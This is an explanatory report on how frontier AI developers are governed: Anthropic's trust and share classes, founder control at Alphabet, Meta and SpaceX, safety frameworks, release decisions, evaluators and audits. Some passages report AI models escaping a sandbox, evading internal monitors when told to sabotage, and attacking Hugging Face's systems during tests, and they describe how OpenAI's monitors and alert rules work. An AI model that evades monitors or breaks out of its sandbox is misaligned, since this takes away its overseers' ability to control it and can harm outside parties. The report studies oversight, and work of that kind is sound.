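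In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way to override the trust. The company could convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, made the same complaint two weeks later, saying that the trust could block important decisions under terms that outsiders could not read.

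In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October prospectus closely and concludes instead that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

Both can be right because they concern different charters. The charter that loops examined dates from before the public offering, when neither the founders' share nor the employees' Class E stock existed, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again. Class E supports Mowshowitz's reading. It pays nothing and gives employees a vote only on a few matters, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". Anthropic therefore probably created the class so that employees' consent would count when someone tries to change the governance structure.

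The founders therefore don't seem able to remove the trust with their 50.1% alone, but they and the employees together probably can. Public investors can't remove it without the founders, since they never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. The outcome depends largely on what proportion of employees must agree and whether Class A must also approve. Anyone relying on the trust can check both in the new charter, which is among Anthropic's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

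Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a fight over control. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei or held back a flagship model for six months. The people able to override the trust would be the founders and staff, many of whom own stock that might lose value because of the decision. But the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their financial motive, and some employees joined because they worry about AI risk, so they might side with the trust. The override also protects the company if the trustees are reckless or incompetent, which is why Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. However, it is a weakness for bystanders who want someone independent to be able to stop the company.

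Anthropic explained in the prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions could not replace a watchful trust, because they leave directors so much discretion.

### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees and had four when Anthropic filed its final prospectus:

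- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October 2026

The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq rules normally reserve such seats for independent directors, but the company is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The committee cannot veto new trustees, but the notice gives Amodei time to object before they take office.

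Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such large decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Mowshowitz objects more to the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. In his view the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic tells investors that the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who had made his career in the field, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

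The choice is defensible. The trustees' main task is to pick good directors, and a hospital's trustees can appoint a capable chief executive without being surgeons. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, whose independence politicians and markets often tested. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, and should be able to follow a technical argument about a dangerous model.

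But a hospital's trustees can also rely on inspectors, medical boards and long-established standards of care, and the equivalents for AI are new. If Anthropic's managers told the trustees that a worrying test result was harmless, the trustees would need either the knowledge to question this or someone independent to ask. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, have backgrounds in medicine and government. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that has to prove its products safe before selling them. Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair, and the trust could answer much of it by giving its fifth seat to an experienced safety researcher.

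### The Pentagon dispute as a test of the mission

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's rules made two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop them, even though Anthropic risked losing an important customer.

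President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted against Anthropic under two separate supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic sued. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in Northern California ruled on 27 August that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. Because Hegseth used two laws, a ruling on one designation does not necessarily settle the other.

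Anthropic could have borne the loss of the $200 million contract, since its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation was more dangerous, because it might have forced companies that work for the military to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic kept its exceptions anyway. The people with most to gain from the refusal included Americans whose messages and movements a surveillance system might have analysed, though they had no contract with Anthropic and no right to demand that it refuse.

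This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious commercial risk for a principle, but it is much weaker evidence about the trust. Amodei announced and defended the decision, and there is no public sign that the trustees or their directors forced it on him. The test of the trust would be a case in which he wanted to give in and the directors stopped him. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's right to choose directors had grown in stages since 2023. In February its appointees were not yet a majority of the board, and the fourth, Narasimhan, joined only in April.

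The benefit-corporation form may have helped, but an ordinary company could have made the same choice and justified it as a way to protect its reputation or keep staff who object to surveillance, so the dispute doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

Anthropic gives investors other examples of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. The second example is weaker evidence of restraint, since focusing on one's best products is also ordinary business sense. Mowshowitz still concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

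### Alphabet

Alphabet, which owns Google, has three classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, own most of Class B and together cast just over half of all votes, about a quarter each. Both are directors, but Sundar Pichai runs the company.

Page and Brin share control of Alphabet but can vote differently, whereas Anthropic's founders vote their special share as a bloc. No one can outvote Page and Brin when they agree, but if they disagree, their votes roughly cancel out and the other shareholders decide. Someone trying to change Alphabet's policy through a shareholder vote therefore has to persuade at least one of them.

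Alphabet's board oversees AI risk mainly through its audit and compliance committee, which also deals with financial reporting, privacy and legal risks. In 2024 some shareholders proposed writing responsibility for AI into the committee's charter. This would have given the committee a clearer duty but no power to stop a model. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. That year, investors also asked Alphabet and Meta to report annually on the risk of generative AI spreading misinformation, and won less than a fifth of the vote at each company.

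### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds about 60% of the votes, according to Webull. His shares, like Page's and Brin's, carry ten votes each. The board could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors and have the new ones reappoint him.

A shareholder proposal that Mark Zuckerberg opposes cannot pass at Meta. Even if three quarters of the other shareholders' votes support it, it gets only 30% of the total. The percentages that companies report after a meeting can therefore be misleading. At Meta, 30% support means that most of the other shareholders disagreed with Zuckerberg, whereas at a company with one vote per share it would mean that most shareholders agreed with management.

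Regulators have had more success in changing Meta's governance. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlement with the company, then called Facebook, required an independent privacy committee on the board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the directors can dismiss them. The committee oversees privacy, so it does not protect against a dangerous model. But the settlement is a useful precedent for anyone seeking a remedy from a regulator, because it shows that an agency can limit a controlling founder's influence over a particular kind of decision.

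The dispute over children's safety also continued after shareholders lost votes at Meta's annual meeting. They had raised the issue for years, and the company had resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, Ya Libnan reports.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models through xAI, has a structure closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's. Elon Musk is chief executive and holds shares with extra votes, which let him keep control of the board after the company went public in 2026. Reuters contrasts Musk's control with Anthropic's plan, which spreads the founders' power among seven people. Four Anthropic founders can still do almost anything that a majority of the general vote allows, but one who wants to do something reckless has to persuade three others, while Musk has no equivalent group to persuade.

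SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas allows listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company of SpaceX's size, a 3% stake costs tens of billions of dollars, so adopting the full threshold would prevent nearly all shareholders from bringing such suits.

xAI once had a stated public purpose. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, and xAI had given up the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The change attracted little notice until reporters found it in Nevada's records in August 2025, so for more than a year users and regulators could easily have believed that xAI still had a legal commitment to the public.

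Other developers could also drop their status as public benefit corporations. In Delaware, this normally requires the approval of the board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless the company's charter makes it harder. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the votes could supply that majority, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust may protect the mission best here, because dropping the status is a rare, visible and easily understood decision, whereas release decisions usually depend on technical evidence and a company may make dozens of them in a year.

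### Who can remove the chief executive or block a release

The board can dismiss the chief executive at all five developers, so the practical difference is who can replace the board.

Anthropic's trust has no formal right to block a release comparable to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Popular AI notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they would have to work through the directors they elect. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic sets out its procedure for such decisions in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from its share structure. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no outside trust or nonprofit that could intervene.

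| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board. The Foundation appoints its members and can replace them. | Management, the company's board or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The board. The trust elects four of its seven members, and the founders' share decides the other three. | Management or the board. The trust can act only through its choice of directors. |
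| Alphabet | The board. Page and Brin can replace its members if they vote together. | Management or the board |
| Meta | Formally the board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members. | Zuckerberg, or the board if he does not replace it |
| SpaceX | Formally the board, but Musk controls its election. | Musk, or the board if he does not replace it |

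## Who decides whether a model is released

A developer's managers have usually tested a model and decided whether to release it before a board or a trust has any reason to step in. The rules for that decision are in the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it then requires. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have such a policy.

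The frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a chatbot encourages one man's delusions, the harm falls far below that threshold, even if it is serious for him. OpenAI also took persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and now handles it through its rules on model behaviour and product use. People with complaints about harm to an individual will rarely be able to show that a company broke its safety framework, but they can use the framework to find out who had the authority to stop the release.

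### OpenAI and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, and a model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. A release goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
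2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group then recommends a release, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards inadequate.
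4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Stokel-Walker described the same division of roles in November 2026. It is less clear how many people still do the work in the first step. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

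The Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up a release. Management appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can decide without it. The SSC is therefore the only real check on the chief executive. The framework, which dates from April 2025, gives the board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, made six months later, gave the SSC its own power to halt a release, so the framework alone understates the committee's power.

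OpenAI first found a model to be Critical in 2026. On 6 August, it concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of its current flagship. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

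In further tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first. It released the model on 3 September.

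The framework requires OpenAI to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for a major release, though the company can redact them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, includes some unflattering results. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors OpenAI uses internally.

None of OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September names the person who approved the release, or mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The announcements give OpenAI's reasons, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the advisory group agreed or whether the committee looked at the case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to record the reports made to the advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees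 can ask for a summary. Someone who later sues should ask for the full record, which should show whether management followed the group's advice.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

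Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept this basic design. If a model came close to a threshold, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but they did not need either body's approval. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

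The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how hard release decisions had become. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous version.

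Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new policy relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety goals, and on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

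Mowshowitz has a point, but the old promise to stop at a threshold gave little guidance if the company could no longer tell whether a model had crossed it. A report that estimates the risk may be more honest than a confident yes or no, but it is also harder to enforce because outsiders can't show that the company crossed a specific line. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, a freedom any company has.

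Since version 3.2, also from April, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. Access to independent experts could help the trustees considerably, since AI safety is not their field, but it does not let them block a release. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and now has separate sections on governance and external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

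### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, the Alphabet unit that develops Gemini, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must then review and approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly.

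As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, because the reviewers approve the release instead of only advising on it. But they work for the company, and management can presumably choose them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes tighter security against theft by insiders but finds the new governance section thin and too reliant on Google's internal judgement. Any appeal from the reviewers would end with Alphabet's board.

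Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level and required the company to stop developing one at its "critical" level. xAI's August 2025 version set a target that a model answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. This target is easier to check than a word such as "acceptable", although the result depends heavily on who chooses the questions. At both companies, the controlling shareholder makes the final decision on a release.

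### How to read a framework as a commitment

Complaints that a developer broke its framework often fail on the verbs. The table shows how much the wording varies within OpenAI's framework.

| Wording | What it commits OpenAI to |
|---|---|
| A model at High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | A firm duty, though OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to test models "when available and feasible" | Little, since OpenAI must also first decide that deeper tests are warranted |
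| The Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Nothing |
| OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model | Nothing, since this is a right that OpenAI reserves for itself |

A commitment that uses the word "will" can still require very little. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put required safeguards in place immediately. That sentence set no deadline and did not define an acceptable level.

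A reader then needs to find the threshold, the safeguard it triggers, any exception based on what competitors do, and the rule for amending the document. OpenAI's clause on Critical hacking ability contains all four, and Astra shows how they work in practice.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. These criteria are fairly specific, but people could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

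OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by deciding what the standard is. A separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently both during development and after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critique, objects that the framework never specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

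OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders should therefore learn when OpenAI uses this exception. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't require an announcement in that case.

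OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's framework and makes a recommendation, and management decides. The framework doesn't require advance notice of changes or the board's consent to them. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year but need not change it.

OpenAI halted only some of its work on Astra. After an earlier security incident, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. A critic could argue that a company that "cannot rule out" a Critical model should stop all work, as if it had one. OpenAI could reply that it did not find Astra to be Critical until about 1 September, by which time it had specified the safeguards. The wording seems to favour OpenAI.

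In the framework, OpenAI also says it "expect[s]" to update the document before any of its models becomes Critical. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra two weeks later. If it didn't, the public had no agreed Critical standard for judging the model's safeguards at release. That is a fair criticism, but the omission is hard to call a breach because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

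### How researchers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) compares the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

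| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company uses | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% |

The four ceilings average to about 54%, which is what one would expect if each part counted for a quarter of the total.

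Governance has by far the largest gap between the median score and the ceiling. A company can appoint a risk officer or let internal auditors examine its decisions without a scientific breakthrough, and at least one developer had already written down something close to most of the governance practices the researchers wanted. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the industry lower its standards together.

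The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and they depend partly on the scorers' judgement. The researchers mostly work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management framework they took their criteria from. A company could reasonably object to some of those criteria, but it would find it harder to explain why it lacks a safeguard that a direct competitor has already adopted.

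The scores are also out of date for the leading companies. Anthropic has replaced the policy that ranked first, so its score of 34% is weak evidence about version 3.4. Google DeepMind has added a governance section. OpenAI has kept the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, but in May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a complaint should specify which one it relies on.

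### Changed rules and late tests

A developer can meet its own standard by changing it shortly before a launch. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of its more dangerous models. The standard already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version did not cover sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard.

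Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been right that few companies could stop a skilled insider. The revision changed the required safeguard, not the threshold that triggered it. But because of its timing, the company did not have to meet the broader standard when it first mattered. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and usually marks the edits, which makes it easier to criticise than a company that replaces its policy without notice. A saved copy of the framework in force on the day of the release would be useful to anyone preparing a complaint.

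Late testing is harder to prove, because an outsider would need to know when each test ended as well as when the model came out. There seems to be no well-documented case of a leading developer finishing a required safety test after a launch, but there are some near misses. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months so that teams would not rush. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also leaves more time for a model to improve without being tested.

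On 22 September, nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. OpenAI doesn't use HealthBench to decide whether a model is Critical, so the mistake probably didn't affect the decision to release Astra. But people who read the system card before the correction saw the wrong scores.

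### Use inside the company before release

Employees can use a model long before customers do. A model that writes and runs code inside the company may be able to reach the internet, so it could harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it.

OpenAI's framework applies to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on existing models. A model rated High for hacking ability needs protections against it acting on its own before "large-scale" internal use, and a model rated Critical needs them throughout development. These rules allow a capable model to run in a small experiment with weaker protection.

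In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No customer was using the models in this test. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those in its experiment, would have prevented the attack.

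OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became more widely available as a coding agent. Automated monitors check the model's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, a substantial increase for a company that is short of computing power.

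In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its review to some large-scale internal uses of models that are very good at AI research. This change covers a danger that a rule about public releases would miss, but the company still decides when internal use is large enough to require review.

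## Checking a developer's claims: evaluators, auditors and staff

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's tests of Astra comes from OpenAI, and other developers also write their own system cards. Three groups can check these accounts. External evaluators test a model or review the company's evidence about it. Auditors check whether the company's controls exist and work as it describes. Employees see the tests and the arguments about them firsthand, and some are willing to speak up.

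### What an external evaluator gets to see

The developer decides how much an evaluator sees. At a minimum, it provides the model as customers will get it, with safeguards that can hide what the model would do for someone who got around them. A more generous developer also provides a version that rarely refuses, the model's written reasoning, internal documents and time with the staff who trained the model.

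Evaluators usually have little time to test a model before its release. The nonprofit METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that some testers got only days with OpenAI's models. METR worked on GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it was published.

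METR relies on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. Commercial firms normally charge the developer, much as accountants charge the companies they audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, which rules out owning shares in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally.

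Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic picked as an evaluator in September 2026, does not fit that rule neatly. Accenture also helps its clients use Claude, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. This work may be a small part of Accenture's income because the firm is so large, but it still gives Accenture a commercial reason to want Claude to do well.

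### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can make METR remove sensitive details.

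Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research may leave less time to test each new model.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Most of the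 METR staff on the assessment judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably become about twice as fast.

The small gap between 1.97 and 2 could matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

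Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors do it. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

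*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the METR team arrived, answers its title question with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

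The objection about social ties has looked weaker since November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. The objection that a developer can revoke evaluators' access is harder to answer. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. Six people also can't watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do.

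METR's reports are of little help to someone with a complaint about an individual harm. METR studied the pace of research and the risk of catastrophe, so its reports contain no evidence on, for example, whether Claude encourages a frightened user's delusions.

### How an audit differs from a model test

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false security alarm shows how evaluators and auditors differ. An evaluator might test whether an AI agent can avoid setting off the alarm. An auditor would pick fifty alerts at random from the complete October log and check how long people took to respond. The agent could pass the evaluator's test even if nobody at the company reads the alerts at night.

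*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper by Gomez, Buick and colleagues, applies the methods of corporate audit to AI developers. An internal audit team checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. The team's head, the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine in the coming months, and the board approves the plan. The company can staff the team itself, hire an outside firm to do the whole job, or combine an in-house chief with outside specialists.

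Internal audit depends on the auditor reporting to the board. Suppose an internal auditor finds that the safety team skipped a test before a launch. If the auditor reports to the executive who approved the launch, that executive can soften the finding or withhold it. The executive can dispute the finding but not change or withhold it when the auditor reports to directors who also control the auditor's appointment and dismissal. Even then, the auditor works for the company, and the public normally doesn't see the report.

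A company usually chooses and pays its external auditor, which can compromise the auditor's independence. The law partly offsets this problem in financial audits. A listed American company must have its accounts audited, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, investors receive the auditor's opinion, and a public regulator inspects the auditor's work. The United States does not yet have a comparable nationwide system for auditing AI developers' safety controls.

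Gomez and colleagues divide a developer's audits into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards such as refusals, reflect how the model really behaves | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection against theft and the response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
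| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger. But people keep finding new ways around safeguards, and a well-behaved model can still be stolen. The paper puts the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would often describe a model that the company had already replaced.

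The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, since no developer had yet tried the full scheme. Their description of current practice is more certain. Developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain standard security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checks developers' overall governance or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This fits the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for internal audit.

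In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no standard to certify compliance with. This argument is strong at the model level but weaker at the other two. It doesn't take a mature science of AI risk to find out whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee saw the test results before Astra's launch, or how many days it had to read them.

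### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Six companies promised to set up most of these checks on 29 September 2026, when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Many reports use its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

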